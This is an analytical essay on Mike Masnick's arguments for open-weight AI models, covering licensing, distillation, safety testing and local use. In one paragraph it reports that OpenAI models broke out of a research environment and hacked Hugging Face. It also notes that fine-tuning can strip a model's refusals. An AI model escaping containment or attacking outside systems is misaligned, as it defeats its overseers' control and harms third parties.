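# Mike Masnick on open-source and open-weight AI models

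## Who Masnick is and what the dispute over open weights is about

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. ChatGPT and Claude are closed models. Their developers keep them on their own servers, or a partner's, and sell access. Since 2023, politicians, AI companies and researchers in the United States have argued over whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, defends them. He thinks many of the proposed rules would leave AI to a few large companies.

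Masnick founded the site Techdirt in 1997 and still edits it. According to Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, the site had published more than 80,000 articles by September 2025. In 2019 he wrote a paper, "Protocols, Not Platforms", for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A protocol is a shared set of technical rules, like those for email. Anyone can build a program that follows them, and a user who dislikes one provider can move to another and still reach the same people. A platform is a single company's service, run on that company's terms. Masnick wanted social media to go back to protocols. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, wanted the same and backed a project that became the social network Bluesky. Masnick has held Dorsey's old seat on Bluesky's board since August 2024. In *Open social stories*, Masnick gave a recent example of what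 he fears from platforms. In August 2026 X, the former Twitter, sent legal threats to Nitter and Xcancel, two services that let people read posts without visiting X, and both went offline. He pointed out that people can already read Bluesky's posts through several independent programs. His case for open AI models starts from the same worry about a single company controlling access.

### What a download gives and what it leaves out

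A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next word in a passage of text, compares its prediction with the real word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, change the same weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the model, including its learned refusals.

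The files are large, but individuals can still run the models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Willison (2026) welcomed as one to run at home, has 30 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 60 gigabytes. Many users round each weight to half a byte, which lowers quality somewhat but shrinks the total to about 15 gigabytes, small enough for the memory of a good laptop. The biggest open-weight models need rented servers, as Masnick explained on Techdirt in July 2026, but whoever rents the servers still decides what runs on them.

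Someone who uses a closed model sends text to a company and gets text back. The company can charge for each request, keep a record, change the model overnight or close the account. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware, so there is no fee per request and no data goes to the developer, as Glyn Moody observed in Techdirt's *Open source stories*. Users can also train the model further on their own material to make it better at tasks such as reading contracts. The same technique can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot take the model back, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers a danger because nobody can revoke access or update the safeguards. Supporters of open weights see the developer's inability to take the model back as the main attraction, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite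 against open models*.

Open-weight models are much less open than open-source software, which lets outsiders read and change all of a program's code. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe. The developer usually withholds the training data, the way it cleaned that data and the exact training procedure. So a programmer who suspects that a model would be safer without text from Reddit cannot remove that text and retrain the model, and a scientist cannot check whether the answers to a test were in the training data. A few developers do release all of this with their models, and Marcus names the Allen Institute's Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples.

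Masnick does not always distinguish "open source" from "open weight". In his March 2026 Techdirt essay, *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web*, he calls the models Qwen, Kimi and Mistral "open source AI"; by July he was mostly writing "open weight". Weights are enough to give him a model on his own computer that no company can switch off, which is much of what he wants. The loose usage is a bigger problem when he draws on the history of open-source software, where outsiders could read the code and find the faults in it.

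### Llama, from leak to licence

These questions first came up in earnest with Meta's Llama. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it had approved. Within days, anyone could download the full model, according to a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* dates the leak to March. Programmers started changing the model at once, and Schneier, in *Open-Source LLMs*, describes how they shrank it until it ran on a laptop. They did this without Meta's training data, so Marcus probably understates what people can do with weights alone.

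That June two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how this had happened. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) argued that, at least for now, a company could update and control a centralized model better than an open one. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, but Llama wrote it. The example is weak, since a swindler hardly needs help with such a note, and the senators admitted that criminals had misused ChatGPT too. Their point about control was stronger, because OpenAI could fix a fault in ChatGPT for everybody, while Meta had no way to change the copies of Llama already in circulation.

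Meta released the next version, Llama 2, deliberately in July 2023. It was free for most commercial uses, and Zuckerberg presented it as open source. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported that any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Very few companies are that big, but Meta’s competitors Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat were at or above that size. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, objected that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and asked Meta to stop using the term.

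A second clause, which affected far more people, prohibited using Llama 2 to improve any other large language model. This ruled out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. This takes much less computing power than learning everything from raw text. It requires access only to the stronger model's answers, not its weights, so a rival can distill a model even if its owner keeps it closed. Meta, the leading champion of open models in 2023, was therefore forbidding by contract a practice that closed labs would later ask Washington to punish.

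Zuckerberg made his full case for open models in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. In the article that LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes, he argued that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta also had a business reason. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison in 2023 that a capable free model makes it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Meta's 2026 model, Muse Glimmer, is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit the number of users.

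### What Masnick wrote before 2026

Although he defends open models, Masnick appears to have written little about Llama. His May 2023 post mentions it only inside a quotation, and a search found no Techdirt posts under his byline on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or the senators' letter.

The quotation concerns a memo by Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau circulated it inside the company in early April 2023, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis made it public in May under the title "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI". A moat, in Warren Buffett's sense, is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Sernau thought Google had none in AI, and wrote that while it watched OpenAI, open-source developers had been "lapping us". Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, recalls that Sernau was reacting to the first capable Llama models and the many variants that volunteers had made of them.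 Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation and is not neutral on open source, yet even he grants that open models then trailed closed ones in several respects and needed months to catch up. Sernau was right that outsiders could move fast, but "lapping" was too strong and still is. In the March 2026 Techdirt essay, Masnick himself put open models six months to a year behind the frontier models, the most capable of their time.

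Masnick took the memo as evidence of why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just testified to the Senate, asking it to license powerful models. In Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, he concluded that Altman wanted Congress to give him protection that the market would not.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that put safety duties on the developers of very large models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Techdirt published two posts opposing it. Law professor Jess Miers wrote the first, Techdirt's *SB 1047*, as a guest, and warned that companies would stop letting others modify their models if they were held responsible for the results. The second, Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, granted that critics had "legitimate concerns" about harm to open-source AI but complained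 that some of them had exaggerated. It sounds like Masnick, but it is safer to treat it as the site's view than as his.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and strong open-weight model. OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, possibly in breach of its terms of service. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says DeepSeek Used Its Work Without Permission*, quotes Masnick saying on Bluesky that OpenAI could not make this argument "without looking very, very silly". OpenAI had, after all, trained its own models on other people's writing without asking them. Masnick therefore held this view of distillation a year and a half before the US Treasury took up the subject.

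### July 2026

The Treasury got involved because of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came close to the American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Masnick rated it a little below them.

Officials in the Trump administration began to talk about restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios pointed out that the government had not yet settled on detailed safety standards for American models. He also told Fox Business that the United States could impose sanctions on foreign labs for "theft", by which he meant distillation. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took the same position. Moonshot was suspected of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Masnick doubted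 because Fable 5 had been on the market only briefly. In June, Anthropic had complained to a Senate committee about distillation by another Chinese company, Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. But David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that scrutiny of open models could end in regulatory capture, with safety rules that mainly protect the largest firms.

On 24 July much of the industry replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia organized and Microsoft published. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct", because a developer loses control of weights once they are released and modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to pay for shared computing power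 and training data. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. They don't specify how to distinguish the two.

More than 200 companies and organizations signed the final text. Many of them earn money when customers run open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, and CoreWeave and Together AI rent out the machines. That does not make their arguments wrong, but it means that they, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest in the outcome.

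Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, after their absence had become news. This was something of a change for OpenAI, which had been warning Washington about distillation. It was now defending the technique, with an exception wide enough to cover its own complaint against DeepSeek.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Amodei explained why on Monday 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition but said this had never been his aim. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed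 with much of the letter but not with its claim that open weights help make AI safer.

Masnick replied on Techdirt on 29 July. He summed up Amodei's position as opposing a ban on open-weight models while supporting a ban on "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". This is a hostile paraphrase, which Masnick softens later in the piece. He concedes that the chip controls, despite their problems, are not aimed at anyone's business model. He also accepts that there are legitimate reasons for safety tests, but warns that mandatory ones could shut out smaller developers. He makes no such concession on distillation, where he thinks a crackdown would only hold back cheaper competitors without improving safety. He also rejects Amodei's doubts about the security of open models as an old complaint about open-source software that experience has already answered.

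## Licensing, testing and distillation rules as protection for large labs

Masnick had made a similar complaint about a different company three years earlier. In May 2023 Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman proposed three, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. A new agency would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example to see whether they could copy themselves and escape from the developer's computers. Outside experts would check that models met the safety standards. Altman had already agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

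### Why Masnick saw a moat

In his Techdirt post, Masnick writes that a few years earlier, people had assumed only Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had enough data and computing power to lead in AI. By the end of 2022 newcomers had proved this wrong, many of them with open models, and someone at Google had since made the same point in a leaked memo. Masnick argues that big companies that fear newcomers often welcome regulation, because they can afford to comply and a newcomer can't. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight of Facebook, and cryptocurrency companies have asked for rules as well. OpenAI seemed to fit the pattern because open models threatened its business and a licence would hold them back, so Masnick read Altman's testimony as a request for protection. He also quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models,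 and who objected that requiring a licence to train models would concentrate power even further.

This shows that a licence could have helped OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence of Altman's motives, and Masnick only calls the selfish explanation "more likely". The other witnesses' positions fit poorly with the idea that large companies back licensing to protect themselves. IBM, a far older company than OpenAI, could easily have paid for a licence, yet its representative, Christina Montgomery, told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency. She wanted to regulate particular uses of AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who ran no large lab, asked for a safety review before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

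Masnick was also impatient with the people he calls "AI Doomers", who warn that AI could kill everyone. He thought they told fanciful stories, neglected the harm that bad algorithms were already doing, and wanted to hand power to a small elite that imagined it could stop the technology. He still allowed that lawmakers should think about what might go wrong and that some rules might be justified, though he named none. His post gave lawmakers reasons to distrust Altman's request but no way to tell a good safety rule from a bad one.

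### The exemption Altman offered

Masnick does not mention that Altman had offered an exemption at the same hearing. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said that it should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. He thought the easiest line would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on what the model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Altman and two colleagues repeated the offer in writing on 22 May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which said that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

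In 2023 this was a good answer. Llama and volunteers' versions of it were much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for future systems, not for what models could already do. The exemption is less reassuring in the longer run, because an open model becomes a serious rival to the leader's best product only when it is nearly as capable, and by then it is probably over the threshold. Altman also expected that a limit on computing power might have to be lowered as training became more efficient, which would extend licensing to models trained with less computing power.

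The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wants more regulation than Masnick does, attacked the exemption in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She thought OpenAI was trying to escape the ordinary duties of a company selling a product, such as documenting its work and submitting to audits. She also thought it would accept heavy regulation of the largest models, knowing that this would help the leading company more than it hurt. Her first point goes too far, because OpenAI asked to exempt smaller models from licensing, not from existing law. Masnick makes the same argument as her second point.

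Masnick's best support on licences comes from Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), in which a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission looks back on the agency's more than three million radio licences. Broadcasting licences came with expectations about competition and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licences ended up protecting the companies that held them. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the airwaves have room for only so many stations, whereas an agency could license any number of AI developers. The former chairman still wanted federal regulation of AI, and proposed standards of conduct for all developers and a new agency to enforce them. His plan is stricter than Altman's in one respect, because small developers would also have to meet the standards.

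### Amodei's three proposals

By July 2026 Anthropic was the lab asking for rules, and its requests were more specific. Dario Amodei describes two fears in the statement Anthropic published. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He is less afraid that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model will behave in ways its developers did not intend.

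His three proposals follow from these fears. Tighter controls on chip exports mainly address the first fear, since China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own. Action against distillation also mainly addresses the first, since distillation lets Chinese labs get more out of the chips they have. Mandatory safety tests before release address the second.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) does not object to the chip controls but criticizes the other two proposals.

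### Distillation

Masnick disputes Bessent's claim that distillation is theft. He calls it a form of learning, much like what the frontier labs did when they trained on everybody else's writing. He adds that Anthropic had built a library of pirated books and had to pay authors a large settlement for it.

The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but the pirated books also weaken Masnick's analogy. He thinks training on a book is a kind of reading that copyright should not restrict, and Anthropic paid its settlement because it had pirated the copies. If training on a book can be acceptable even though pirating it is wrong, the same distinction can apply to learning from a model's answers and using false accounts to get them. A law could punish the false accounts and leave distillation itself legal. Amodei says he wants to target only "industrial-scale" operations, which suggests a similarly narrow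 rule, but he doesn't say where industrial scale begins. A vague rule could deter small developers who use distillation in ordinary ways.

Sharing reports of distillation attacks could also harm competition, a worry Masnick does not raise. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June, Anthropic (2026) calls for channels through which the largest developers can report these attacks to the government and to each other. The channels would help them catch a customer who moves from one lab to the next, but would also let a few dominant companies share information about who is trying to compete with them.

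Masnick's other argument is that a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety". Amodei wants to test every sufficiently capable model before release. If the tests work, they will find a dangerous capability whether the model learned it from raw text or from Claude's answers.

That is a good reply to Amodei's lesser fear, but it doesn't address the greater one. Testing before public release doesn't cover a model that its developer never releases. Amodei's own example is a model that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives to the People's Liberation Army for use in drones. He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. Masnick quotes Amodei's explanation of how distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up, but when he discusses the Chinese Communist Party, he answers a different concern, about the party's influence over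 the models. People who run the weights themselves can adjust a model to counter that influence, as he points out, but they can't control what an army does with its own copy.

Masnick and Amodei agree that distilled models trail the originals. Masnick infers that the leading labs should stay ahead by improving their products. Amodei says that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, which he considers too close. That judgment depends on how fast an army can turn a better model into better weapons, and neither man offers evidence on this. Amodei's case also depends on enforcement, because an American crackdown will mostly inconvenience honest customers if Chinese labs can keep collecting answers through middlemen.

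### Who can afford the tests

Masnick worries that legally required testing could become expensive "box-checking" that only the largest companies can manage. He adds that vetting technologies in advance has tended to work badly and often hands the market to foreign competitors. David Sacks made a similar objection in August, saying that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

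Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the many rules they must follow. On foreign competition, he noted that China already has some AI rules stricter than American ones, such as those on identifying AI-generated content. He granted that big restaurant chains probably find compliance easier. The restaurant comparison favors his argument, though, because an inspection costs little relative to running a kitchen, and the proportion could be very different for an AI developer.

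In an example with invented figures, the required tests cost $5 million per model, whoever makes it. A large lab spends $1 billion on training and a small company spends $20 million. With no exemption, the tests cost the large lab 0.5% of its training budget and the small company 25%. Lawmakers could exempt small companies or less capable models, but only the first exemption would cover a small company with a strong model.

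| Hypothetical developer | No exemption | Small companies exempt | Less capable models exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab, strong model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Small company, weak model | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Small company, strong model | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Anthropic has backed both kinds of exemption. The June framework applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so the small company pays nothing, however strong its model is. In July Amodei wrote instead that all sufficiently capable models should go through testing, and he welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. A small company with a strong model would then pay the full 25%. Masnick should care most about this company,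 because distillation is one of the few ways a small developer can get a strong model.

Exempting small companies could leave a dangerous model untested, while exempting only weak models would put the heaviest burden on the most efficient newcomers. A government could avoid this dilemma by paying for the tests. Anthropic suggests public money for evaluators and, ideally, a government agency that can evaluate models itself. Masnick discusses neither exemptions nor public funding in his July post, a serious omission because Amodei had mentioned the exemption for less capable models two days earlier.

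His worry about box-checking still has some merit. Under the June framework, a developer above the thresholds would have to publish a safety plan, certify every year that it had followed the plan, report on its risks every six months and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. Anthropic can easily afford this. Kahn puts its annualized revenue in August at $65 billion, 130 times the $500 million threshold. A rival with revenue of $600 million and a large enough model would have to file the same reports and spend a much bigger share of its revenue on them. Amodei wrote on X that month that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The thresholds support his claim for startups, but they do much less to help middle-sized companies, which may be better placed than any startup to challenge Anthropic.

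### Alarm as marketing

In his July post, Masnick writes that Anthropic often seems to treat "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy. He says the company talks up the danger of its tools, then presents itself as the protector people need. He allows that the warnings may be partly true, but finds it convenient that they also justify restrictions on cheaper and more open alternatives.

Alexander (2026) answers charges of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointing out that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, quit Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI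 or Anthropic existed.

Alexander's evidence makes it very hard to believe that Anthropic invented the alarm to sell its products, though a survey of opinion cannot establish how large the danger is. The evidence is much less useful for judging whether Anthropic's proposed rules are good. Amodei can be sincere about the danger and still unknowingly prefer the remedies that burden his own company least. Masnick's suspicion is therefore a good reason to read the proposals closely, but not to dismiss the danger, which could be real even if Anthropic profits from the fear of it.

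Kahn reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. This makes the warnings about losing control of AI look much less like salesmanship. But the models belonged to a closed lab, so the incident supports stricter testing and containment at the big companies and gives no particular reason to restrict open weights.

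### The calls to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He acknowledged that his support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the labs. He also wants speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

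Masnick does not appear to have answered either essay, and his argument about moats would need some changes to fit them. A speed limit at the frontier restrains the leading companies and gives open models time to catch up, which is the opposite of what a moat does. It would protect the leaders if every follower also had to slow down on reaching the frontier, because then nobody could overtake them. Paying for evaluators inside a lab, like paying for the tests, would be hardest for a small developer with a strong model. Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls, which would make it harder for Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, to catch up during the slowdown.

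## Competition, local models and control by users

Masnick opposes these rules partly because of what he thinks people could do with AI on their own. He explained this in a March 2026 Techdirt essay, four months before his reply to Amodei.

### How the web closed

Masnick started making web pages in about 1994, when anyone could open a page's code in the browser, copy a piece of it and change it. He once admired the sliding doors on an online magazine's page, and a week later he had his own version. He gives two reasons why most people stopped doing this. CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control how a page looks and behaves, made websites far better but took real skill to write. Then companies like Facebook offered people a box to type in and a large audience, which left them little reason to build their own sites. He blames the platforms more, though he thinks the two problems made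 each other worse.

Masnick believes coding agents can remove the technical barrier. A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program from a description, runs it and fixes the errors. He had an agent build a video-conferencing platform on a Saturday he mostly spent building a fence, and he has since held staff meetings on it. He also built a replacement for a commercial writing tool and keeps adjusting it. When old projects cluttered his list of articles, he described the problem and worked out a fix with the agent.

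Critics of such software say that it is often buggy and insecure, and that people who can't read code can't check it. Masnick answers that these problems matter for a product with millions of customers, but much less for a personal tool with one user. His answer applies to his task list but not to the video platform, which his staff also use and where a security hole could expose their meetings.

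Coding agents can help people build any program they like, but those people still need to reach others, and a platform can block the program. Masnick therefore thinks AI and open protocols need each other. He argues that protocols will remain a hobby for programmers without AI, and that people who build with AI need protocols to avoid being stuck inside someone else's platform. His task list, for example, sends him a morning briefing that covers Bluesky posts he may need to answer. This works because Bluesky's protocol lets any program read the posts, whereas a company that merely grants access can withdraw it.

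Masnick's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has been making websites for three decades. His argument also fits poorly with his own history of the web. If people left their own sites mainly because Facebook was easier and had a bigger audience, coding agents remove the difficulty but not the lack of an audience, which was the larger obstacle.

### Switching landlords

Masnick acknowledges that many of the best coding agents come from large AI companies, so using OpenAI to escape from Meta would be "just switching landlords". His first answer is that paying customers of closed models have more control than they realize, because the companies generally don't train on their data or make their money from it as social networks do. That addresses privacy, but not the risk of losing access. In his July post on Techdirt, Masnick himself describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable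 for a while because of the US government, which he thought had panicked over nothing.

Masnick could have emphasized more that a finished program doesn't depend on the agent that wrote it. If an AI company closed his account, his video platform would still run. But he would need another model to change it, or to power features such as the editorial review in his writing tool.

His second answer, which matters more to him, is that people don't have to use the closed models. He runs one of Alibaba's Qwen models on his own machine with Ollama, a program for running models locally. He finds it slower and less sophisticated, but it works, and he uses local models when he can. He thinks open models are often already good enough for the personal tools he has in mind. He concludes that AI started in the hands of a few companies and is getting more open, whereas social media started out decentralized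 before a few companies captured it.

People gave up their own websites for the convenience of social media, and a slow local model is at the same disadvantage against ChatGPT. But people stay on Facebook mainly because their friends are there, and AI companies don't have that hold on their users. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Qwen may lose saved chats and some quality, but won't lose touch with friends. Open models can also help people who never use them, since a closed lab has to keep its prices down if customers can easily leave.

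### Which models fit in a home

Masnick lists Qwen, Kimi and Mistral as models that can run without the cloud on "certain hardware". The hardware needed depends mainly on how much memory the weights take up. The table compares a model with 27 billion weights, a practical size for home use, with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to its developer's description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Model | 2 bytes per weight | 1 byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
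|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Moonshot publishes K3's weights at about half a byte each, so the download is roughly 1,400 gigabytes. The smaller model, compressed to the same degree, needs about a hundredth of that. It fits on a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some space left for the text it is processing.

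K3's design reduces the computation needed to run it but not the memory. Moonshot divided most of the weights into 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each word or piece of a word, so only 104 billion weights are in use at any moment. But the next word may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory.

Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its data-centre servers, fitted with Nvidia's B300 chips. Renting one B300 cost about $7.19 an hour in late November, according to a price index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, a server with eight of them costs about $58 an hour, or almost $1,400 a day. Unlike a household, a company can spread this cost over hundreds of employees. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, was already too big for nearly every home when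 Masnick wrote his essay. K2 has a trillion weights, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*, and would take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight.

So most people who want K3 will pay a company to run it for them, which makes them dependent on a provider again. That provider has less power over them than OpenAI has over its customers, because other companies with enough servers can offer the same model, as far as its licence allows. A customer who dislikes one host can move to another and keep the model. This is close to what Masnick wanted for social media, though it gives users less independence than he gets from his own Qwen model.

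### How far behind open models are

In March Masnick estimated that open models were six months to a year behind the frontier. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wider range of 3 to 12 months for how far Chinese AI was behind American AI, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

K3 suggests that the gap in July was near the low end, at least for some kinds of work. It came fourth in the world on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, a little behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported. Moonshot's own table compares the same three models:

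| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Moonshot chose the tests, and some of its comparisons are not quite fair. On another coding test, SWE-Marathon, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35, but Moonshot notes that Fable 5 used a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

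A November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) gives a rough measure of the gap in months. In September, an American AI company said that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees' Republican chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, so the example mostly suggests that Masnick's lower figure was about right.

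These figures don't apply to the Qwen model on Masnick's own computer, which is probably further behind because a developer's small models are usually weaker than its large ones of the same age. In 2026, people mostly had to choose between a model nearly as good as the frontier and one small enough to run at home, though Masnick's essay makes it easy to assume that one model can be both.

### Linux or Huawei

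In July Masnick also argued that an open-weight model could become the AI equivalent of Linux. Linux is a free operating system that programmers around the world improve together, and it now runs much of the internet. Companies would still pay to use frontier models for their hardest work, but they would build most of their software on whichever open model had become standard. If developers spend years building on Kimi or Qwen, those models will be the standard. American restrictions on open weights would then "get everything precisely backwards", because the open ecosystem would grow anyway, on foreign models.

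He also calls the open letter published by Microsoft "exactly correct" on competition and lock-in. The signatories argue that when many organizations can adapt and run a strong model, labs, cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers all have to compete. They also say customers worry about becoming tied to one provider and losing what they have built there. Amodei largely agreed, though he thought open weights strengthened competition "at least for some use cases". Little of Masnick's disagreement with him is therefore about whether open models are useful to customers.

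Airbnb, for example, runs customized Qwen models on an American provider's servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House report. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, a food delivery company that also uses Chinese models and signed the open letter, had paid a Chinese developer for the models. Price is a large part of the appeal. Chinese models can cost as little as a seventeenth of what comparable American ones do, according to Huxiu's translation.

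The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, agree with Masnick that open models can become infrastructure, but the prospect alarms them. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think models will be even harder to remove, because companies rename them and build them into other products. They also admit that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance.

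Airbnb's reliance on Alibaba's Qwen is only partly like a phone company's reliance on Huawei or a programmer's on Linux. A phone company needs Huawei for spare parts and updates, but Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep running if Alibaba disappeared. Linux programmers have all the code, so they can write the next version without the original author. Airbnb can adapt the Qwen it has, but it can't train the next one from scratch without Alibaba's data and a lot of computing power. A company that builds on an open model is therefore fairly safe from losing that model, but much less sure of getting a better one.

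Low prices may also be weak evidence of healthy competition. The chairmen say that state funds and subsidized computing help China's leading developers bear heavy losses. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that China was using state money to kill competition. The usual danger of selling below cost is that the seller raises its prices once its rivals have gone. Open weights limit this danger for models already released, because hosts can keep offering them cheaply, but they don't stop a developer from charging more for its next model.

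### What Washington has done since July

Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that the ban officials discussed in July would have been hard to enforce, since anyone can download and copy the weights. American companies were still free to use Chinese models in November, when the chairmen complained that so many did. But the government has taken at least two narrower steps.

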